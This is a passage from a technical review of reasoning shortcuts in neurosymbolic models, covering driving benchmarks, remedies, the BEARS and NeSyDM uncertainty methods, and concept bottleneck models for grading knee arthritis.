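The rules for turning use none of the concepts for stopping, so decisions about turns can't reveal that an extractor mistakes pedestrians for red lights. This limits how much it helps to have four actions instead of one.

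### Scores on real dashcam images

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, choosing it because its output always obeys the rules. A pretrained object-detection network reduced each frame to 2,048 numbers, and a smaller network predicted all 21 concepts from them. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the test-frame F1 scores over the four actions and over the 21 concepts.

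| Model | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, trained on actions only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| DeepProbLog with an entropy penalty | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| DeepProbLog with concept supervision | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| extractor trained on marked concepts only, rules applied afterwards | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| concept bottleneck model with extra unnamed concepts | 0.708 | 0.621 |

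Trained on actions alone, DeepProbLog made some of the best decisions in the table but had by far the worst concepts. Across runs, the standard deviation was only 0.001 for the action score but 0.062 for the concept score, so networks that decided equally well had learned noticeably different concepts.

The extractor trained directly on the labelled concepts scored only 0.603, presumably because the concepts are hard to recognise and some labels are wrong. That score is therefore a better standard for comparison than a perfect one. Missing supervision accounts for about 0.21 of the shortfall from a perfect score, and ordinary errors probably explain most of the rest.

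The decisions were not very good either, with an action score of 0.714. The definition of a reasoning shortcut assumes a perfect fit, so some of the wrong concepts in DeepProbLog may be mistakes that better training would remove. But training on actions clearly did little to teach the extractor the concepts, since adding marks greatly improved the concepts without improving the actions.

Sawada and Nakamura's bottleneck model uses a learned linear layer to compute actions from both named and unnamed concepts. Nothing forces its decisions to obey the traffic rules or to depend mainly on the named concepts, which people can read.

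Marconato and colleagues also compared true and predicted concepts for each action. For some actions, DeepProbLog had mapped every true combination of concepts to the same predicted combination, so the inference layer received the same reason for the action whatever was on the road. Marconato and colleagues don't report how often the model mistook a pedestrian for a red light on BDD-OIA, and this confusion is given here as an example of what the rules permit.

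The published concept counts don't reliably show how much training data there was for pedestrians. They list 5,255 frames with a rider as an obstacle, 233 with a car and 163 with a person. These proportions are hard to believe for ordinary traffic, so some rows of the table are probably misaligned.

### Changing the rules on a synthetic road

SDD-OIA keeps the concepts, actions and default rules of BDD-OIA but replaces the photographs with computer-generated traffic scenes. The generator first draws the actions at random, with each equally common, then picks a combination of concepts that leads to them. It chooses matching objects, places them on a grid that represents a crossroads, and renders the view from the car. This ensures that every concept is visible and that every combination has one correct set of actions, which real photographs can't guarantee. The standard version has 6,820 training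 images, 1,464 images each for validation and testing, and 1,000 out-of-distribution images.

For the out-of-distribution test, Bortolotti and colleagues added an emergency variable to the rules. The normal rules apply when there is no emergency, and alternative rules for stopping and turning apply when there is one, so that the vehicle may cross a red light. (The formula in their paper attaches both sets of rules to "no emergency", and the one in the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues attaches the normal rules to the alarm. Both appear to be misprints, but a slip like this in a real rule base would be dangerous even if every concept were correct.)

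The study compared five models, each trained ten times. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks received the rules and the correct actions. A concept bottleneck model received no rules but had labels for nine safety-relevant concepts on about 700 images. The other two were a plain neural network and a small network built on CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions.

| Model | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts | Concept collapse | F1 for actions, out-of-distribution |
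|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| plain neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| network built on CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Concept collapse measures how much a model merges different situations. It is 1 − p/m, where p is the number of distinct concept combinations the model predicts and m is the number that occur in either the predictions or the ground truth. The extractor that never predicts a pedestrian turns four real situations into two predicted ones, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. DeepProbLog's collapse was 0.86, which means it predicted only about one in seven of the combinations.

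Every model did worse on the out-of-distribution images, but the losses only partly fit the view that wrong concepts cause errors when the rules change. DeepProbLog lost 0.18 and Logic Tensor Networks lost 0.10, which is consistent with that view. However, the bottleneck model had the best concepts and still lost 0.15, while the CLIP network had the lowest concept score and lost only 0.09.

Part of the explanation is that the concept scores are not comparable. The plain network and the CLIP network have no concept layer, so the researchers used TCAV, which trains a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to look for each concept. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that TCAV can miss concepts the network has learned. These two networks also have no rules to exchange, so their scores presumably depend on how often the old decisions remain correct and how well the networks handle the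 new images.

The experiment also lacks a control. A DeepProbLog model with correct concepts, tested under the same emergency rules, would show how much of the 0.18 loss comes from bad grounding and how much from unfamiliar scenes. Without that comparison, the result suggests that shortcuts do harm but doesn't measure how much.

### The imagined ambulance

The emergency test is based on the 2023 example of an ambulance that mistakes pedestrians for red lights. The example is a thought experiment that involved no trained system, and it shows that an accident is possible but not how likely one is.

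For the simplified car, 27 groundings always get "stop" and "go" right under the normal rule. Of these, 12 recognise a pedestrian whenever one is present, with or without a red light. The other 15 miss the pedestrian in at least one of these situations, and an ambulance using them would drive on in that situation. Of the 12 safe groundings, 8 would make the ambulance stop needlessly at an ordinary red light, so only 4 of the 27 give the right decision in every emergency. These are counts of possible groundings, and training may heavily favour some of them.

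SDD-OIA measures failure instead of imagining it, but the result is much less specific. Its score averages four actions and also drops when a model stops needlessly at a red light, so it doesn't show how often a model would have driven at a pedestrian. For a safety case, engineers would want a separate figure for scenes with both an emergency and a pedestrian. The generator could produce as many of these scenes as they need.

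### Marking the concepts by hand

Concept supervision adds a second penalty to training. For each marked concept, the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the extractor gave the marked value. On BDD-OIA, concept supervision raised the concept score from 0.394 to 0.605, the largest gain from any single remedy.

Marking 21 concepts on every training frame is laborious, requiring 337,722 yes-or-no judgements. Marking a few concepts on some of the images takes less work. On SDD-OIA, the bottleneck model had marks on about a tenth of its training images and got the best concept score of the five models. Its action score was poor, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to a final layer too simple for the traffic rules.

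Concept supervision also lowered DeepProbLog's action score on BDD-OIA, from 0.714 to 0.682, probably partly because of the concept labels themselves. In many frames where a left turn was allowed, annotators had marked the concepts that would permit it as absent. DeepProbLog can't output "turn left" unless it predicts concepts that permit it, so on these frames it can match the concept labels or the correct action, but not both. Marconato and colleagues report that every version of the model predicted these concepts as absent, and that the concepts for turning left still collapsed under supervision.

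A digit experiment from the same 2023 paper shows that marks can fail even when they are correct and sufficient. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the network sees sums of two even digits or two odd digits, from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Marking just the digits 4 and 9 should be enough. If the network reads 4 correctly, the sum 4 + 6 = 10 fixes the 6, 4 + 8 = 12 fixes the 8, and the remaining even digits follow. The 9 does the same for the odd digits. These are the results for DeepProbLog, which read each digit separately:

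| Remedy | F1 for sums | F1 for digits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.851 | 0.001 |
| reconstruction | 0.798 | 0.001 |
| entropy penalty | 0.981 | 0.001 |
| marks on 4 and 9 | 0.849 | 0.001 |
| marks and entropy penalty | 0.919 | 0.880 |
| marks, entropy penalty and reconstruction | 0.954 | 0.962 |

The marks alone did not help, even though they leave only one grounding that fits everything. In the run that Marconato and colleagues examined, the network misread even the 4s and 9s, so training had got stuck before it satisfied the marks. They had also tuned the training settings for good sums, as is common. Someone who tunes a system only for its decisions may discard the settings under which the marks would have worked.

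The outcome also depends on the architecture. With marks and the entropy penalty, Logic Tensor Networks reached a digit score of 0.986, but the Semantic Loss reached only 0.415. The version tested computes the sum with an extra neural layer, which can make up for misread digits.

### One labelled example of each concept

Prototypes reduce the marking to a few images per concept, or even one. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the average for the labelled examples of a concept is its prototype. The system then compares a new image x with each prototype:

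p(c | x) = exp(−d(x, c)²) / Σ exp(−d(x, c′)²), summed over all possible values c′ of the concept

Here d(x, c) is the distance between the image and the prototype for c. If a traffic light has a squared distance of 1 from the "red" prototype and 3 from the "green" one, and these are the only options, "red" gets a probability of about 0.88. A red light that resembles the labelled example is therefore unlikely to be classified as green, even if the rules would allow it.

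*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) combines prototypes with a search through the possible explanations of a label. Before training, a solver stores combinations of concepts that satisfy the rules. For each training example, the method keeps several combinations that fit the label, proposes changes to them, and favours those closest to the prototypes. It then trains the network towards a weighted average of these candidates. An earlier prototype method by Andolfi and Giunchiglia needed a training loss designed for each task. The new method uses the same loss for all tasks, reaches similar accuracy, and takes up to 50% less time per pass through the data.

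The tests used one labelled example per concept and no driving data. On MNIST-EvenOdd, digit accuracy was 96%, compared with 27% for a similar search without prototypes. On 4 × 4 Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits and labelled only as valid or invalid, digit accuracy was 99%, compared with 32%. Sudoku is an especially hard case for learning from labels because a valid board stays valid however the four digits swap names. At least 24 groundings therefore fit every label, and the prototypes distinguish between them. The third task was Kand-Logic, which uses patterns of coloured shapes.

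### Why marks and prototypes leave shortcuts on BDD-OIA

Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview reports that concept supervision and prototypes do not remove every shortcut on BDD-OIA, although both do on simpler tasks. One reason is probably the large number of concept combinations. If people annotate ν of the M combinations that share a label, an extractor that processes the whole scene at once can still assign concepts to the rest in M^(M − ν) ways. With 280 combinations for "stop", annotating all but one would still leave 280 possibilities for the last. Real networks carry over much of what they learn from similar scenes, which makes the problem smaller, but what they carry over is not guaranteed to be right. Takemura and colleagues' repair method also had to fix every output for BDD-OIA.

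The formula for concept supervision also assumes that every label is correct, but the labels for left turns in BDD-OIA are often wrong. Training on those wrong labels directly teaches the model the wrong concept.

Prototypes are also harder to use with whole scenes. An image of a handwritten 4 shows only a 4, but a frame chosen as an example of "pedestrian" may also show a green light, three cars and a solid line, and its prototype will reflect all of them. Cropping the frame to individual objects would help with concepts such as pedestrians and traffic lights, but not with concepts such as a clear road, which is the absence of obstacles and can look very different from one frame to the next.

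### Remedies that need no marks

The entropy penalty is the only remedy Marconato and colleagues tried on BDD-OIA that needs no concept labels. It discourages the network from using a few concepts for everything by favoring solutions in which each possible value of a concept is equally common across the data. It is very easy to add and raised the concept score from 0.394 to 0.481, but the confusion matrices still showed concepts collapsing.

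For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is lowest when the extractor marks the concept as present in half the images. Suppose pedestrians appear in 5% of frames. A perfect extractor would have an entropy of 0.29 for this concept, where 1 is the maximum. An extractor that reported pedestrians in half of all frames would have an entropy of 1 and therefore a lower penalty, even though most of its detections would be false. The penalty is also the same for a correct grounding and one that swaps two equally common concepts.

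Adding rules addresses the main cause of the problem, but it requires experts, and the right rule may not exist. BDD-OIA already has a rule that a light can't be red and green at once. An extractor that reads a pedestrian as a red light while the real light is green can satisfy this rule by leaving the green light out of its prediction, and the label will still be "stop". Engineers also can't ban pedestrians and red lights from appearing together, because on real roads they do.

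Training on several tasks has the same effect as joining their rules. In an experiment with the digits 0 to 3, DeepProbLog's digit score was 0 after learning from sums and 0.376 after learning from products, but 0.998 after learning from both. This approach requires a second set of labels, which for driving would have to depend on the stopping concepts differently from the first set. Labels for whether an ambulance on call should stop would separate pedestrians from red lights well, but someone would have to collect them.

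Processing objects separately can remove shortcuts altogether on simple tasks. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on the XOR of three bits and on digit addition until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these had learned a shortcut when the network took in the whole input at once, depending on the task and the method, but none had when it processed each part separately. All the models in the MNIST-EvenOdd table also read digits separately, but they still failed because so many pairs were missing from training. Bortolotti and colleagues describe the same weakness in scenes of 3D objects, where a network that processes each object on its own can still mistake blue cones for red pyramids if some combinations of colour and shape never occur in training. Neither of the driving experiments processed objects separately.

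A related restriction requires every output to stand for a different concept. An extractor then cannot merge pedestrians with red lights, but it can still swap them. Takemura and colleagues found at least 10,000 mappings that met this requirement and fitted their handmade BDD-OIA examples.

Reconstruction, in which the network redraws its input from the predicted concepts, did not improve digit recognition when used alone on MNIST-EvenOdd, and it made the sums less accurate. Marconato and colleagues expect reconstruction to be difficult with complex inputs, and a street scene is much harder to redraw than two digits.

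The evidence on driving is thinner still for smoothing, contrastive learning and abduction:

- Smoothing divides the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature, which makes its predictions less certain. With raw scores of 4 and 0 for two options, a temperature of 4 lowers the probability of the preferred one from 0.98 to 0.73. The theory gives limits on concept error for smoothed extractors, but the system may no longer be able to fit its labels perfectly, and a hesitant wrong concept is still wrong.
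- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for related inputs and different outputs for unrelated ones. It can separate things that look different without any concept marks, but it doesn't supply their names. CLIP's pretraining is of this kind, which may be why the CLIP network lost the least on SDD-OIA.
- Abduction can entrench whatever reading the network happened to favour early in training. The search with prototypes is in effect a repair of this weakness.

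For a driving system today, the most defensible choice is to mark the concepts involved in dangerous mistakes, add the entropy penalty with a small weight, and measure concept scores directly. This would still leave shortcuts among the unmarked concepts. Another approach is to accept the ambiguity and have the system report it, for example with an ensemble of networks that disagree.

### When correct decisions are enough

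In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues argue that shortcuts leave label accuracy and rule compliance intact, so neurosymbolic systems remain usable when nothing else is needed. The BDD-OIA results support this. The model with the best action score in the table has a concept score of 0.481, and adding concept annotations made the decisions slightly worse, so an engineer who needed only the action would have had no reason to add them.

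This reasoning holds if the decision is the system's only output, the rules stay fixed, and the training data cover the combinations of concepts that occur in use. Developers can still change the rules if they collect new labels and retrain and retest the whole system, but they can't keep the old extractor and just edit the rules.

Nobody else can safely rely on the concepts either to explain an accident or to check the system against a requirement such as "always stop when there is a pedestrian". A system whose extractor never predicts a pedestrian would pass that check no matter how it drives.

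The reply also assumes that the decisions are accurate. None of the models tested on BDD-OIA met that condition, since the best action score was 0.72.

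## Systems that report which of their concepts are ambiguous

When developers cannot remove every shortcut, they can build a system that shows which of its concepts are ambiguous. Suppose a car's rules and training images determine what a green light looks like but allow an extractor to confuse pedestrians with red lights. A shortcut-aware extractor would report high confidence for green lights and low confidence for pedestrians and red lights. Engineers would then know not to trust an explanation that cites a red light.

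*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) sets three requirements for a system that reports which of its concepts are ambiguous. The system should be accurate and confident about unambiguous concepts and uncertain about the rest, its label predictions should stay accurate, and its training should not need costly concept annotations. In the paper's tests, DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks all failed the first requirement.

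### Why badly grounded concepts get high confidence

The tests measured calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, researchers group predictions by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. If a network is 90% confident in each of 100 readings and gets 40 right, its calibration error is 0.5.

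On MNIST-Half, the task with only four sums of the digits 0 to 4, DeepProbLog got 98% of the sums right but only 43% of the digits. Its calibration error was 0.02 for sums and 0.69 for digits, so its confidence in the answer gave no hint that the digits were wrong. (The digit figures don't quite fit together. A network that was certain of every reading and got 43% right would have an error of 0.57, so the study probably computed accuracy and calibration differently. Comparisons between methods are safer than the absolute values.)

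The training objective partly explains this. When two groundings both fit the labels, a blend of them scores no better than either one alone, so the objective does not reward uncertainty between them, and training tends to strengthen whichever grounding the network favoured early on.

Most neurosymbolic systems treat concepts as independent given the image and multiply their probabilities. This keeps the computation manageable, but *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that it biases systems towards committing to a single reading of the concepts.

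### Two good readings become four combinations

In the XOR task, if one extractor reads both digits, flipping every bit is the only shortcut. Given an image of a 1 and a 0, with the label 1, a system that reports this ambiguity accurately would give half its probability to (1,0) and half to (0,1). An extractor that treats the digits independently can only represent this uncertainty by giving each digit a 0.5 chance of being 1.

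| Reading of the two digits | Label | Honest uncertainty | Independent digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Half the probability now falls on combinations that give the wrong label. More generally, if the first digit is 1 with probability p and the second with probability q, the correct label gets probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This equals 1 only if one digit is certain to be 1 and the other 0. Even mild uncertainty, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, lowers it to 0.82, so training penalizes any uncertainty about either digit.

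van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained such a system 20 times. Every run learned the labels, but 11 runs flipped every digit, with high confidence. Which grounding a run learned was close to a coin toss.

The same problem arises with the car. An extractor that treats concepts as independent can give a red light a probability of 1 and a pedestrian an intermediate probability, because the red light means "stop" with or without a pedestrian. But if the uncertainty is about which of the two is present, and the extractor gives each a probability of 0.5, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to neither being present, and therefore to "go".

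van Krieken and colleagues turned this into a general result. An independent extractor can represent doubt over a set of groundings only if, in every situation, the possible readings agree on some concepts and include every combination of the others. It can represent every possible weighting of the groundings only if each situation has a single reading, or two readings that differ in exactly one concept. The proof covers the most powerful independent extractor imaginable, so a larger network would not help. Rules that meet the condition in effect supervise some concepts fully and others not at all, and the researchers consider such rules meaningless in practice.

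Assuming independence is also a problem when something blocks part of the view, because the true probabilities of the hidden objects may then depend on one another. An extractor that assumes independence cannot represent such dependence, even in a task without shortcuts.

### When independence does no harm

Faronius and Dos Martires argued in 2025 that independence is not an issue in neurosymbolic AI. Their test case, Traffic Lights MNIST, gives the label 0 only when both digits are 1. The network learns what a 1 looks like from those pairs and can then identify the 0s by elimination. When van Krieken and colleagues ran this task, an independent extractor read 99.9% of the digits correctly. They accept the result but point out that the task has no shortcuts. Both sides can therefore be right, because independence prevents a network from expressing warranted uncertainty only when the labels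 leave some concepts ambiguous.

Languages such as DeepProbLog can in principle express dependence between concepts if someone adds extra variables to the program, but standard benchmarks come with fixed programs that lack these variables.

Dropping the independence assumption is not enough to make extractors report ambiguity, because more flexible extractors can also settle on one reading. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore tried a different loss, which rewards equal probability for every combination of concepts that fits the label. All the versions below predicted more than 99.7% of labels correctly.

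| Extractor and loss | Digit accuracy, Traffic Lights | Calibration error, Traffic Lights | Calibration error, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent digits, usual loss | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.550 |
| one output per pair of digits, equal-probability loss | 0.757 | 0.008 | 0.066 |
| one digit after the other, usual loss | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.550 |
| one digit after the other, equal-probability loss | 0.888 | 0.150 | 0.102 |

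No version did well on both tasks. The equal-probability loss makes the network uncertain on XOR, where uncertainty is appropriate, but also on Traffic Lights, where other examples would resolve the ambiguity. For every pair with the label 1, its target is a probability of one third on each of (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), which makes 0 the more probable reading of each digit. A network that matched this target exactly would read about 75% of the digits correctly, almost the same as the second version's score. A better target would spread probability only over the groundings that fit the whole training set.

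### BEARS: an ensemble that disagrees

BEARS, short for "BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts", tries to find those groundings by training several extractors that solve the task in different ways. It works as follows:

1. Train one extractor in the usual way.
2. Train another on the same images and labels, with a bonus for predicting concepts that differ from the ensemble's average.
3. Repeat until the ensemble is large enough. The researchers used 5 members for digits and shapes and 20 for BDD-OIA.
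4. For a new image, average the probabilities that the members give to each complete combination of concepts.

When training member t, BEARS maximises:

log p_t(y | x; K) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(c | x) ‖ average of p₁ to p_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t(c | x))

The first term rewards correct labels. KL measures how far the member's concept probabilities are from the average, H is the entropy of those probabilities, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The average includes the new member, so the KL term can't exceed log t, which is log 2 (about 0.69) for the second member.

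Suppose the first extractor labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light". The second can get the full bonus by labeling both as "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives each label a probability of 0.5 and an empty road a probability of 0, so "stop" keeps a probability of 1. This works because BEARS averages the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts. Averaging each concept separately and then multiplying would again give an empty road a probability of 0.25.

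On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for digits from 0.69 to 0.37. Among the competing methods, randomly switching off neurons left the error at 0.69, a statistical approximation around the trained weights reduced it to 0.65, and an ordinary ensemble reduced it to 0.64. The first two of these methods produce variations of one trained network, and these variations usually share its grounding.

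BEARS was also uncertain about the right digit names, which were all of them except 0. Three groundings fit the four sums: the correct one, the shortcut that reads both 2 and 4 as 3, and one that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. The name "1" is ambiguous even though all three groundings read an image of a 1 correctly, because the last one also outputs "1" for a 3.

### NeSyDM: one concept at a time

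van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, replaced the ensemble with a single network, NeSyDM. It starts with every concept masked. The network predicts the masked concepts from the image and from any concepts already revealed, then reveals one by drawing its value at random from the predicted probabilities. It repeats this until no masks are left.

For a pair of digits with XOR label 1, the first draw might give 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it gives 1, the network can predict 0 for the other digit with near certainty. Repeated sampling produces (1,0) and (0,1) half the time each, and almost never the invalid pairs (0,0) and (1,1). Each step treats the remaining concepts as independent, so NeSyDM can reuse existing methods for applying rules, but the sequence as a whole captures how the concepts depend on one another.

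During training, NeSyDM samples a combination of concepts that fits the label, masks part of it, and teaches the network to restore the missing values. Two further loss terms reward correct labels and a wide spread of concept predictions. To make a decision, the system applies the rules to many concept samples and takes the most frequent label.

### Results on digits and driving

The table compares plain DeepProbLog, BEARS built on DeepProbLog, and NeSyDM, using figures from van Krieken and colleagues. They averaged the results over ten runs for NeSyDM and five for each of the other two.

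| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, label accuracy | 0.982 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| MNIST-Half, digit accuracy | 0.428 | 0.433 | 0.712 |
| MNIST-Half, calibration error for digits | 0.694 | 0.368 | 0.046 |
| MNIST-Half, label accuracy on unseen sums | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.283 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, label accuracy | 0.708 | 0.920 | 0.983 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, digit accuracy | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.203 |
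| MNIST-EvenOdd, calibration error for digits | 0.810 | 0.288 | 0.026 |
| BDD-OIA, F1 for actions | 0.637 | 0.608 | 0.617 |
| BDD-OIA, F1 for concepts | 0.104 | 0.193 | 0.185 |
| BDD-OIA, calibration error for concepts | 0.389 | 0.160 | 0.189 |

NeSyDM was clearly better on digits, but this depended on training that encouraged spread only among combinations that fit the label, as in the version shown in the digit rows. A version without that restriction had a calibration error of 0.379 on MNIST-Half, no better than BEARS. NeSyDM's higher digit accuracy is also hard to rely on. The labels fit all three groundings of MNIST-Half equally well, so the gain must come from some bias in the network or its training, which might favor the wrong grounding on another task.

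On the BDD-OIA driving task, BEARS predicted concepts slightly better and was slightly better calibrated, while NeSyDM made slightly better decisions. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues says NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS in calibration, which is true of the digit tasks but not of BDD-OIA.

Van Krieken and colleagues recomputed the driving figures from the original runs after finding bugs in the code for the metrics. The BEARS paper had reported that calibration error on BDD-OIA fell from 0.84 to 0.58. The recomputed scores still show an improvement, but the correction lowered DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 0.34 to 0.10. They also found bugs in the rsbench code, so other driving scores computed with it may need checking.

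A low calibration error does not make a concept useful. If pedestrians appear in 5% of frames, an extractor that gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.05 on every frame is perfectly calibrated but never detects a pedestrian. Engineers therefore also need to know whether the probability rises when a pedestrian is present.

### Computing cost

The last member of a five-member BEARS ensemble took six to seven times as long per batch to train on MNIST-Half as plain DeepProbLog. Each member adds to the total training time, but Marconato and colleagues consider 5 to 10 members enough in most cases.

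NeSyDM trains only one network. Each experiment took between 1 and 17 hours on an older graphics card, and van Krieken and colleagues estimate that repeating all their runs would take about 600 hours. NeSyDM also works on problems too large for exact methods. On a 30 × 30 map with five possible travel costs per square, it found a shortest path 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method.

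The computation becomes heavy when engineers want to read the system's uncertainty. The researchers drew 1,000 samples per input to estimate the concept probabilities. With 21 driving concepts revealed one by one, that means about 21,000 passes through a small network for every frame. Drawing only 100 samples would be faster but less precise, with a standard error of 0.05 for an estimated probability of 0.5.

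### Choosing which concepts to mark

People can also use concept uncertainty to find where their annotations would help most. Marconato and colleagues tested this on Kandinsky, a puzzle in which a system sees three images, each containing three coloured shapes, and must decide whether the third follows the same pattern as the first two. The rules depend only on whether shapes or colours match, so a system can solve the puzzle even if it swaps the names of some shapes or colours.

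The researchers began by labelling ten red squares. These labels still allow a shortcut in which the system names shapes by their colour, calling every red object a square, every blue one a circle and every yellow one a triangle. At each step, the method picked the ten objects with the highest concept entropy and revealed their true shape and colour. If a single extractor always calls a blue square a circle, its entropy is zero and the method never selects that object. If half the ensemble calls it a circle and half calls it a square, the entropy is at its maximum for two options and the method selects the object first.

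When BEARS chose which objects to annotate, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries, from a training set of roughly 36,000 objects. Choosing objects by plain DeepProbLog's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random, and both levelled off at about 75%. Since neither alternative reached 90%, the experiment doesn't show how many annotations BEARS saved.

This result is encouraging for driving, but Kandinsky is a much easier task. The researchers had cropped each object by hand, and an annotator only had to choose one of three shapes and one of three colours for it.

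### What uncertainty cannot do

An ensemble cannot reveal a shortcut that all its members share. Marconato and colleagues found that members tended to converge on the same shortcut when the weights on diversity were too low. Setting the weights too high made the members differ but fit the labels less well. On BDD-OIA, 20 members also have to represent about 10⁹⁰³ possible groundings. Two members can be enough to expose a particular confusion, but only if they predict the confused concepts differently.

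The members may share other weaknesses. All 20 used the output of the same pretrained detector, so if that output contains no trace of a distant pedestrian, disagreement between members cannot reveal the omission. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that a concept is well grounded.

NeSyDM has a similar weakness, because its entropy term must be strong enough to preserve several interpretations. Van Krieken and colleagues tuned that term to balance calibration against accuracy. Measuring concept calibration requires labeled concepts, so developers who train without labels still need some to check the result.

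Reporting uncertainty does not correct the concepts either. BEARS nearly halved the calibration error on MNIST-Half, but digit accuracy stayed at 43%, and the system got only about 6% of unseen sums right. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues therefore treat awareness as a complement to the remedies for shortcuts, to be used once developers have tried every realistic remedy. They also consider it plausible that diffusion-based systems have shortcuts.

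A safety-critical system also needs a rule for what to do when it is uncertain about a concept. Suppose an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency uses an ensemble of five models. Three classify both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and two classify both as "pedestrian". When a pedestrian steps out during an emergency, the ensemble gives "go" a probability of 0.6. If the ambulance takes the most probable action, it drives on, even though its concept predictions are very uncertain.

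Engineers could instead make the vehicle stop whenever "pedestrian" has a probability above 0.05. This would prevent the accident, but the vehicle would also stop at every red light, because "pedestrian" gets the same probability of 0.4 there. The emergency rule would then be useless until someone labels enough concepts for the system to distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

The right response also depends on the source of the uncertainty. In BEARS, the entropy of the averaged prediction is the sum of how much the ensemble members disagree and how uncertain they are individually. Fog should mostly raise individual uncertainty, and slowing down may help the car see better. A shortcut should mostly raise disagreement, which will persist at any speed and in clear weather until developers add labels, data or rules.

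## Medical images read through named clinical findings

Concept labels are easier to get in medicine than in driving, because doctors often record the findings that led them to a diagnosis. A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray, for example, looks for bone spurs and for narrowing of the space between the bones. Developers can train a concept extractor on these recorded findings. A concept bottleneck model scores each finding, then computes the diagnosis or grade from the scores. Most of these models also learn the second step from data, whereas the car in the earlier sections used a written rule. A clinician who disagrees with a finding can change its score, and the model recomputes the grade.

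### The knee X-ray experiment

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived and named this older design. They used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows patients at risk of the disease. The label was the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, with the two lowest grades merged to give a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were findings that radiologists had also graded, such as joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification.

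The researchers trained the model in three ways. In independent training, the extractor learns the findings from the images, and a small second network learns to compute the grade from the radiologists' findings. In sequential training, the second network learns from the extractor's predictions instead. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a weight the developers choose.

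| Model | Error in the grade | Average error in the findings |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| joint (λ = 1) | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 0.680 |

These are root mean square errors, so all the models were typically off by a little under half a grade. Passing the prediction through ten findings cost no accuracy. It also saved data, since the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the dataset to match the standard network. (The 0.680 comes from a simple classifier that looked for the findings inside the standard network after training.)

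To simulate corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted findings with the recorded ones, in a fixed order. Replacing two of the ten findings lowered the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

No clinician took part in this test, and it probably makes the method look better than it is. Radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade, so each correction gave the model part of the answer. A clinician making these corrections in practice would also make mistakes. *ClinNet* (2026), which describes a newer grading system, notes that readers often disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings, especially in early disease.

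The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the results don't show how well the model would work at another hospital. *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs* (2019) reports accuracy for separate findings on images from MOST, another knee study. Accuracy, averaged so that rare grades counted as much as common ones, was 80% to 83% for joint space narrowing but only 65% to 73% for bone spurs, so a clinician would have good reason to check the spurs first.

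### How a correct finding can carry the diagnosis

One of Koh and colleagues' joint models got slightly worse when they replaced its predicted findings with the true ones. They had trained it with little weight on the findings (λ = 0.01). The problem in such a model is leakage, the extra information that concept scores can carry.

Suppose two patients both have a bone spur, but only one has severe arthritis. The presence of a spur doesn't distinguish them. But the extractor scores the spur between 0 and 1, and small differences in that score can encode the diagnosis. The second network then learns to predict severe arthritis whenever the score is above 0.9.

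| Patient | Bone spur | Severe arthritis | Spur score | Prediction | Prediction after a radiologist confirms the spur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.95 | severe | severe |
| B | yes | no | 0.85 | not severe | severe |

Both scores are well above 0.5, so a test of the findings would count both as correct. The diagnoses are also correct. But when a radiologist correctly confirms patient B's spur by setting its score to 1, the change erases the hidden signal and the model switches to the wrong diagnosis.

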